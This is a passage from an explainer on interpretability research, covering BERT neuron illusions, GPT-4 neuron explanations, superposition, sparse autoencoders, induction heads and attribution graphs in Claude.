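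Neuron 221 was typical. The researchers picked 25 neurons at random and had two people look for a pattern in the ten sentences from one of four collections that most activated each neuron. They did the same for random directions and for sets of randomly chosen sentences, without telling the annotators which sets those were.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
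| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Sentences picked at random | 14% |

The patterns were real in the sense that people found them far more often than in random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. The first is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and the second is that it places the four collections in different regions. If every sentence were a point on a map, the ten northernmost points from the Quora collection would likely be near one another, so those sentences would probably be similar. They might all be about songs without "north" standing for songs, and the northernmost sentences from the novels would be about something else. The third reason is that people see patterns that aren't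 there. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

The researchers also sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23 to 30 per cent of all pairs of a neuron and a word, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce. BERT therefore does have some directions that mean the same thing across collections, but a list of ten top sentences from one source is a bad way to find them.

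The result applies less directly to the comparison with dog detectors than the paper's title suggests. The "neurons" were the 768 numbers in a single vector that BERT's last layer produces to summarize the sentence, not neurons in an MLP layer, each of which passes its own total through a non-linear function. When Bau's team randomly mixed the channels of an image network, most of the matches with human concepts disappeared, so the individual channels matched concepts better than random mixtures did. The individual numbers in BERT's summary vector apparently had no such advantage, and there may have been little reason to expect one. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested that the illusion occurs there as well.

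*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial answer by choosing neurons according to their effect on the output. A neuron that makes a particular next token more likely should do so whatever the text is about. The study also drew its examples from many kinds of text, which would make a pattern peculiar to one kind easier to notice. It didn't examine what these neurons do when they are only moderately active.

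### Letting another model write the labels

Even if the top examples were reliable, nobody could read them for every neuron in a large model. Researchers had first automated this step for images. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected human descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven vision networks, three for each unit, and used them to train a system called MILAN. Network Dissection could only choose from a fixed list of concepts, but MILAN writes its own phrases, such as "grass around animals". It looks at the image regions that activate a unit most and picks the description with the highest value of

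log p(description, given the regions) − 0.2 × log p(description)

The first term is high for descriptions that a person would likely give these regions. The second rewards descriptions that people rarely use, so it favours specific ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people would call a unit's regions "text" with probability 0.3 and "text on screens" with probability 0.2, and that across all units these phrases have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "text" scores −0.74 and "text on screens" scores −0.23, so MILAN picks the second.

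MILAN's descriptions were closer to human-written ones than Network Dissection's labels were, but they left things out. One unit responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's description omitted the cupcakes, which made a polysemantic neuron look like an ordinary dog detector.

The following year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, lay out the procedure:

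1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these to GPT-4 with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some test passages, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that the prediction is no help.

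GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,000 of them, well under 1 per cent, got a description that scored at least 0.8. The "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply when OpenAI tried the method on larger models.

This could mean that most language-model neurons respond to a jumble of things, or that GPT-4 was bad at describing them. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and stronger models wrote better ones than weaker models. OpenAI also points out that a short phrase can't fully describe a neuron with complicated behaviour, or one that represents something people have no word for. Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the project, argued in 2026 that most neurons in language models are understandable.

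### What a good score is worth

A high score did not guarantee a good description either. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". GPT-4 might describe it as responding to the word "stop". On the words "don't stop now", the real activations might be 0, 10 and 0, and the description predicts exactly that, so it scores 1. If the test also includes "bus stop sign", the description wrongly predicts another 10, and the score falls to 0.63. But the test used just ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five picked at random. If one passage in a hundred contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 5 per cent, so the test would nearly always miss the mistake.

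Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, therefore wrote new test sentences. They tested 300 of the about 1,700 neurons in the published data with scores of at least 0.8, a group that made up 0.6 per cent of all neurons. The neurons were active in 64 per cent of cases where the text fitted their descriptions, but the text fitted in only 50 per cent of cases where they were active. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

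This is a strict test, because it counts any activation above zero. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also gave many weak responses to images that didn't seem to contain a suitable curve, and most people would still call them curve detectors. But the descriptions here were chosen as the best of more than 300,000.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron stores the year, copying its activation from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests on groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times or places. Neurons picked by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons picked at random, except for numbers. Neurons picked because their activations tracked the concept had far more effect, but it took hundreds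 of them. In no task was changing a single neuron enough, which makes the sentiment neuron of 2017 look like an exception.

Part of the difficulty is that the descriptions are vague. More than 30 per cent contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which makes it hard to say whether pasta would count. Olah's team had avoided this in 2018 by labelling floppy-ear detectors with pictures instead of words, but no equally compact picture shows what activates a language-model neuron. Even a description of what activates a neuron can leave its purpose unclear. OpenAI notes that a neuron that responds to full stops might be used to count sentences or to predict a capital letter.

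Bills's team also looked for directions that are easier to describe than single neurons. They started with a random direction in one layer, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted it to fit the description better, and repeated the last two steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. The comparison favors the directions because only they were adjusted to score well. The experiment shows that the layer contains directions GPT-4 can describe well, but not that GPT-2 uses them.

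## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2025

By the time GPT-4 failed to describe most of GPT-2's neurons, many researchers already suspected that single neurons were the wrong things to describe. One possible reason is superposition, which Olah's team had proposed in 2020, partly because of units like the cat-and-car neuron. A neuron that helps store several features looks jumbled even when each feature is simple.

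The alternative is to look for directions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) collects several reasons to expect features there. Earlier researchers had found that if you take the list of numbers a program uses for "king", subtract the list for "man" and add the list for "woman", you get roughly the list for "queen", so gender seems to have its own direction. Directions are also easy for a network to use, because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum and can pick out a direction in one step.

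A transformer's architecture gives no special status to the individual numbers in its residual stream. If someone rotated the whole list of numbers and undid the rotation in the weights that read it, the model would give the same answers. In MLP layers, however, the non-linear function in each neuron makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

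A list of 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the length of the list, which leaves room for many more than 1,000 features. The drawback is interference, where activating one feature looks like slightly activating others.

### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own. Each input x is a list of features with values between 0 and 1, and each feature is zero most of the time. A tiny network has to squeeze x into a shorter list and then recover it:

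stored = Wx

recovered = ReLU(Wᵀ × stored + b)

W gives each feature a direction in the shorter list, and the second step measures how far the stored list points in each of those directions. Errors on important features count for more in training. The team's example of an important feature is a floppy-ear detector in a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

With five features and room for only two numbers, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active all the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

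The pentagon can be checked by hand. Its five directions, named in order around the circle, are ear, snout, wheel, baseball and flower. Each has length one and is 72 degrees from its neighbours. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. If only the ear is active, at strength 1, the five measurements are 1 for the ear, 0.31 for the snout and the flower, and −0.81 for the wheel and the baseball. A bias of −0.31 brings the two neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The table shows the outputs for this input and some others.

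| Active in the input | Ear | Snout | Wheel | Baseball | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ear and snout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ear and wheel | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature comes back somewhat weakened but correctly identified, and two neighbouring features come back perfectly. But an ear and a wheel together come back as a snout, which wasn't in the input, because the ear and the wheel largely cancel each other and each adds 0.31 to the snout between them. When all five features are active, they cancel completely.

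Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each feature is active 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, more than one is active in only 8 per cent of inputs, and half of the possible pairs are neighbours. If each is active half the time, more than one is active in 81 per cent of inputs. Without the ReLU, all the overlaps would remain as errors, and Elhage and colleagues show that storing more features than dimensions would never help.

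The experiment shows that networks can use superposition and when it would help them, but not that large language models do use it. Cammarata later argued that superposition is hardly necessary in language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspected that the neat shapes were partly peculiar to their setup. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes other training objectives and kinds of data that lead to different arrangements. It also notes that some quantities in real language models lie along curves or take up several dimensions, so a single direction can't represent them fully.

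### Training a second network to find the features

Anthropic's researchers tried to build language models without superposition and gave up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a small calculation. Suppose that four contexts are equally common, that a different token follows each, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model can predict the next token with certainty in that context, but in the other three it has to divide its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss, the usual measure of error in predicting tokens, is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two contexts, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts, even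 though nothing is in superposition.

The team decided to leave the language model as it was and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to take its activations apart:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and save the activations of one layer. Call the list of activations at one token x.
2. The encoder, a layer of ordinary ReLU neurons, turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, f₁, f₂ and so on.
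3. The decoder has a direction for each feature, d₁, d₂ and so on, all of length one. It rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the decoder, but not the language model, to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct x from thousands of slightly active features that mean nothing on their own.

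The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose one direction stands for "dog" and another, at right angles to it, stands for whatever sets Labradors apart. A text about a Labrador has strength 1 on both. The autoencoder can use both features, which adds 2λ to the loss, or a single "Labrador" feature that points halfway between them, which has an activation of 1.41 and adds only 1.41λ. The penalty also makes activations too low. For a feature whose true strength is 1, the activation f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf is 1 − λ/2.

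At this point each feature is identified only by a number. Researchers name it as they named the ear detectors, by examining what activates it, which is now passages of text instead of photos. Because there are thousands or millions of features, they usually have a language model suggest names and then test those names by the method OpenAI used for neurons.

### Apostrophes and Arabic script

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score the features, they followed OpenAI's method, in which GPT-4 named each feature from five passages and GPT-3.5 predicted its activations from the name. In the early layers, the autoencoder features scored far higher than the individual numbers in the residual stream, random directions or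 directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last, perhaps because features there are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown.

The first five features on one layer's unordered list give an idea of typical quality. Among them, a feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that predictions based on its name were worse than chance.

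Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model more closely, one with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activations. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn saw passages from the whole range of activations, because judging by the top examples alone can mislead. The median score for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant that Jermyn couldn't guess what the neuron might represent.

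An automated test gave a smaller difference. Claude read a description of each feature or neuron and judged whether that feature or neuron would make particular tokens more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

One of the features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text are Arabic, but they make up 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. When the feature is active, it makes Arabic characters more likely to come next. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of languages that includes only a little Arabic, so inspecting the neurons one by one would not have revealed the feature. The effect on the next token is important evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder had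 access only to the layer's activations, not to what the model did with them.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A one-layer model contains very little information about the world, and it wasn't clear that the method would work on a model people actually use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

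The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and it responds more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. When the researchers gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, this feature was the most active each time. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. In this respect it resembles the CLIP neuron that responds to both photos of Spider-Man and the word "spider".

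The researchers then steered the model by fixing the feature at ten times its highest normal activation. Claude's answers turned to the bridge, and it even described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes in the way its name suggests. But the activation was far above anything that occurs in ordinary use, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature normally does.

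Researchers tested another feature, for errors in computer code, in a way more like checking an ear detector on ears without dogs. The feature responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, and also to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised the feature's activation while Claude processed correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the result the code would have given without the mistake.

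The name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only the feature's strong activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the text at the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own ratings. Judging by eye from the published graph, strong activations make up less than a tenth of the total. A "code error" feature with the same pattern would be a poor error detector because it would constantly activate on correct code. Templeton and colleagues had already played down the weak activations, arguing that the strongest ones affect the model most. A commenter on the critique suggested weighting each activation by its size, as Cammarata and Goh had done for the curve detectors.

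To compare features with neurons, Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations. Its predictions were clearly better for the features. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, which the team took as evidence that the autoencoder wasn't simply finding neurons again. The critique notes that 0.3 is very high for such data, since a simulation with random numbers didn't reach 0.02. The features are evidently not copies of neurons, but some neurons seem to carry much of the same information.

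### What has replaced the ear detector

In explanations of language models, features like the Golden Gate feature now have the role that the floppy-ear channel had for InceptionV1. They respond to something a person can name, and changing them changes the output. But the floppy-ear channel is part of InceptionV1, which computes the channel's activation for every photo and passes it to the next layer. The autoencoder's encoder, which is not part of Claude, computes the Golden Gate feature's activation, and only the feature's direction lies in Claude's own activations.

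A layer of InceptionV1 also has a fixed set of channels, which together make up its entire output. With an autoencoder, researchers choose the number of features and the strength of the penalty, and the features add up to only an approximation of what the model computed. "Claude has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" is therefore a claim about both Claude and the autoencoder, and a fault in the autoencoder could make it wrong even if everyone agrees on what activates the feature.

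### Back to the curve detectors

Nobody knows what features an autoencoder should find in a language model, so it is hard to tell whether it has found the right ones. InceptionV1 offers a better test because researchers had already studied its ten curve-detecting neurons in detail and knew that they left some angles uncovered. In 2024, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five of the network's early layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at angles that had no neuron. Gorton tested the features with the same kind of artificial curves as the original study, so the two sets of detectors are directly comparable.

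The autoencoders also split up neurons with more than one meaning. One neuron responds to curves at two very different angles. Most of its activity separated into one feature for each angle and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature weakened and the other two grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the researcher's choice of penalty affects which features appear.

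Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, and it covers only layers well before those that detect dog heads and floppy ears. For some layers, the autoencoders covered only one of the parallel branches into which InceptionV1 divides its filters, but later experiments showed that many features spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and gives examples of features that spread across layers as well.

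### What the autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders don't reproduce a model's activations exactly. The three trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent may be missing from the features. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with an autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Roughly, the model's predictions became as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

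Bricken and colleagues' 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of what the MLP layer contributes to the model's predictions, and their largest autoencoder, with a weaker penalty, preserved 94.5 per cent. They warn against reading too much into these percentages, because each further gain is likely to need more features than the last. The worry from 2020 about the unexplained 5 per cent of a network's weights is more serious here, since the unexplained part is often larger.

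Making the list of features longer helps less than one might expect. In the largest autoencoder for Claude, 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The "over 30 million features" in Amodei's account include only about 12 million that were active. This may be fixable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a design that controls the number of active features directly instead of penalising the sum of their activations, and reports few dead features even at the largest sizes.

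Features for rare concepts are harder to find. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. A concept tends to get its own feature only if it is common enough, and they estimated that capturing one that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion active features. Finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than training Claude did. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

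### Features that split, overlap or fail to reappear

The features also change with the length of the list. The smallest autoencoder for Claude has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. Bricken and colleagues, who had seen the same thing in their one-layer model, suggest that the model has many fine-grained features in tight clusters and that a short list summarises each cluster. If so, the exact length matters less, and short lists might be useful as overviews. But some features merge as the list grows, so the splits don't form a neat tree. Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no point that stood out as the right one. They took this as some evidence that there may be no single correct way to divide up the activations.

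The Labrador calculation shows how one feature can absorb part of another. Once the autoencoder has a "Labrador" feature that includes the "dog" direction, it reduces its penalty by leaving the "dog" feature inactive for Labradors. The "dog" feature then responds to beagles and spaniels but not to Labradors. Real features have similar gaps. The Arabic feature does not respond to the prefix "al-", which activates a more specialised feature instead. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature does not respond to apostrophes in words such as "don't" and "we'll", which have features of their own. Someone who monitored a model through a single clearly named feature could therefore miss the cases that another feature covers.

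A catalogue of one model's features could help with the next model if the same features reappear. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starting weights, with a separate autoencoder for each. The median correlation between each feature in the first model and the most similar feature in the second was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is better evidence of recurrence than researchers had for most of InceptionV1's neurons, but the two models had the same design and training text.

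Other comparisons are less favourable. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* searched the features published for Claude's largest autoencoder for counterparts to 22 safety-related features from the smallest, and found only seven. The feature for descriptions of phishing attacks, for example, had no counterpart. A reader replied that Anthropic's published lists probably weren't complete and that a full search would find more counterparts.

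### Plausible features from a random network

An autoencoder might also find features that reflect the text more than the model. To test this, researchers can train one on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the usual automated scores don't distinguish such a transformer from a trained one.

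A transformer starts with a different list of numbers for each token, and layers with random weights don't erase those differences. So an autoencoder can still find a feature for the word "span", and a language model can easily describe that feature.

Bricken and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They too got many features for single words, but they couldn't make sense of most of the others, whereas the trained model had features for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences. Their second argument, about the features' effects on the output, is stronger. We wouldn't expect an "Arabic" feature in a random model to make Arabic characters more likely when it is active, so sensible effects on the output must come from what the model has learned. A high score for a feature's name is weak evidence on its own, much weaker than changing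 the feature and checking what the model writes.

### Concepts without a name

A feature also does well on these scores only if a person or a language model can describe it. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but decided against it. They argued that if AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had discovered an important chemical structure, that structure would be a feature even if people did not understand it at first. They preferred to define a feature as a property for which a large enough network would reliably set aside a neuron, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

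A rater's score could easily miss a real feature, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Their shortest list had a single feature for base64, a way of writing any kind of data as letters and digits. In a longer list, it split into three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers eventually noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. A rater in a hurry would have marked it as meaningless. This feature could be described, but a network trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime may well have useful concepts for which people have no word. A feature for such a concept would score badly however carefully people inspected it.

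Researchers' preference for features they can name also influences which methods they keep. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their numerical measures but, for reasons they didn't understand, made the features harder to interpret. They counted it as a failure. They may have been right, but the features could also have been closer to the ones Claude uses, and testing how easy the features are to describe can't distinguish these cases.

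Without the requirement that features be nameable, researchers could mistake an autoencoder's errors for real concepts, because a feature produced by mistake looks just as meaningless as a concept nobody has a word for. They can look for evidence that doesn't depend on names. Bricken and colleagues matched features between their two models purely by comparing activations, and researchers can also measure how removing a feature changes a model's predictions, whether or not the feature has a label.

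## How features combine inside language models, 2021 to 2025

A list of a language model's features, named or not, corresponds at best to a list of the dog parts that InceptionV1 detects, such as ears, snout and fur. InceptionV1's dog-head detector also depends on the weights between these features, which make its response depend on where the snout and neck are. To find out whether language models have comparable connections, researchers had to start with attention, which InceptionV1 lacks.

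In InceptionV1, the weight between a snout channel and a head channel depends only on their relative position and is the same for every photo. A transformer's attention head instead computes, for each new text, how much information every position receives from each earlier one. Each position has a query and a key, which determine where the head copies information from, and a value, which determines what it copies. All three are lists of numbers. To score an earlier position, the head multiplies the current position's query by the earlier position's key, number by number, and adds up the products. Softmax turns the scores into shares, and the head adds the values, weighted by these shares, to the current position's residual stream.

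### Induction heads

The best-understood attention circuit continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the circuit makes "Sally" more likely to come next. Anthropic researchers found it in 2021 in small transformers without MLP layers, and a larger study followed from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the position after it. The second, the induction head itself, compares the current token with this copied information and reads from the position where the two match. Here is how that works for "Aunt Sally laughed and then Aunt", with made-up scores:

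| Token | Copied there by the first head | Score for the final "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|
| Aunt | nothing | 0 |
| Sally | Aunt | 4 |
| laughed | Sally | 0 |
| and | laughed | 0 |
| then | and | 0 |
| Aunt | then | 0 |

Softmax gives "Sally" 92 per cent of the attention, and the head copies "Sally" into the prediction. A single head couldn't do this, because without the first head the key at "Sally" has no information about the token before it. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, which makes it more like a small general-purpose program than a detector for one combination of parts.

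Olsson and colleagues find induction heads by showing a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Because the tokens are random, a head can't qualify by relying on familiar phrases.

The researchers wanted to know how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which here means using earlier tokens to predict later ones better. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, in the same short period that induction heads formed. At 0.4, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the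 50th.

The jump in in-context learning could have coincided with the formation of induction heads by chance, so the researchers also intervened. One-layer models normally show no such jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers did not run removal experiments on the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence there was mostly correlational. Some induction heads in those models did more than copy. One attended to the matching words in another language when the text contained a translation.

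The researchers found induction heads in every model they studied with more than one layer. This is good evidence that a circuit can recur across models, although many of these models had trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers also saw signs that GPT-2 sometimes gets the same result differently, by copying the position of the earlier "Aunt" and moving one place forward. If so, models can perform the same function using different circuits.

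### How to draw a graph for one prompt

An induction head repeats something that is already in the text. "Texas" isn't in the Dallas question at all, so the model has to produce it on the way to "Austin". Anthropic published a method for tracing such steps in March 2025. It comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, and a companion study applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model:

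1. Train a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what an MLP layer does, by predicting the layer's output from its input. In this version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Together, the features make up a replacement for the model's MLP neurons.
2. Run one prompt through the original model and record where its attention heads read. Keep these attention patterns fixed.
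3. Add whatever the transcoder got wrong as "error nodes", so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, as its activation times the weight between them.
5. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, and group similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph. Its arithmetic is more reliable than that of the attribution method researchers used for the floppy-ear channels, because holding the attention patterns fixed makes every direct connection linear. If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The contributions add up exactly to the later feature's total input.

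The features only partly replace the neurons. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder, run without error nodes, gave the same most likely token as the original model on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues note that the other steps also work with the model's own neurons, and researchers returned to that option in 2026.

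### From Dallas to Austin

The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), starts with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude could reach the answer, "Austin", through a memorised association with Dallas or by working out the state first. The graph of connections between features contains both routes. In the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that make the names of capital cities more likely. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". In the memorised route, Dallas connects directly to Austin.

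Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

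The swap is strong evidence for the middle step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento. Some of the other results are weaker than they look, because the method holds activations fixed in the layers where the researchers intervene, and so certain effects on nearby features are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers. They also grouped the "Texas" features by hand, and one of them responds to law and government in Texas.

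The Dallas circuit is the closest match so far to a dog head made of ears and a snout, because two named features combine to produce a third. But Texas isn't part of Austin in the way a snout is part of a head. The dog-head circuit checks whether its inputs are in the right places, while the Dallas circuit retrieves a fact that fits two conditions.

### A rhyme before the line begins

Another case has no obvious counterpart in an image classifier. Asked to continue a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line.

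The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between, contributing to "like" through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude ended the next line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. In the original couplet, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

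The researchers call this planning. Their experiments show that a feature for a possible last word can be active early and influence the rest of the line, but they found such features in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word, or Claude may have written the line without choosing an ending first.

### What the graphs leave out

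Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes. When a request to write malware was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, error nodes replaced nearly everything on the disguised words, and nobody could trace why Claude refused.

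The most serious gap is attention. The graph shows what information a head moves but not why, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. For a text about Aunt Sally, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two "Aunts", which an induction head uses to find the word to copy. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a step back from what researchers could already explain in much smaller models.

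The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", which doesn't explain why 1945 was the right choice. In further experiments, the team had to find by hand three features that seem to mark the correct option and influence where the attention heads read.

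Active features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, although many features promote that word. Inactive features can matter too, if another feature has switched them off, but the graphs omit these unless a researcher already suspects they are important.

### Eyes, ears and dogs made of text

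Language models also have features for the parts of animals, including parts drawn in ASCII art, which builds pictures out of ordinary characters, and in SVG, a code that describes pictures as shapes with sizes and positions. *ASCIIEval*, a benchmark for recognising ASCII art, reports accuracy above 70 per cent for commercial models in certain categories when they receive the art as text.

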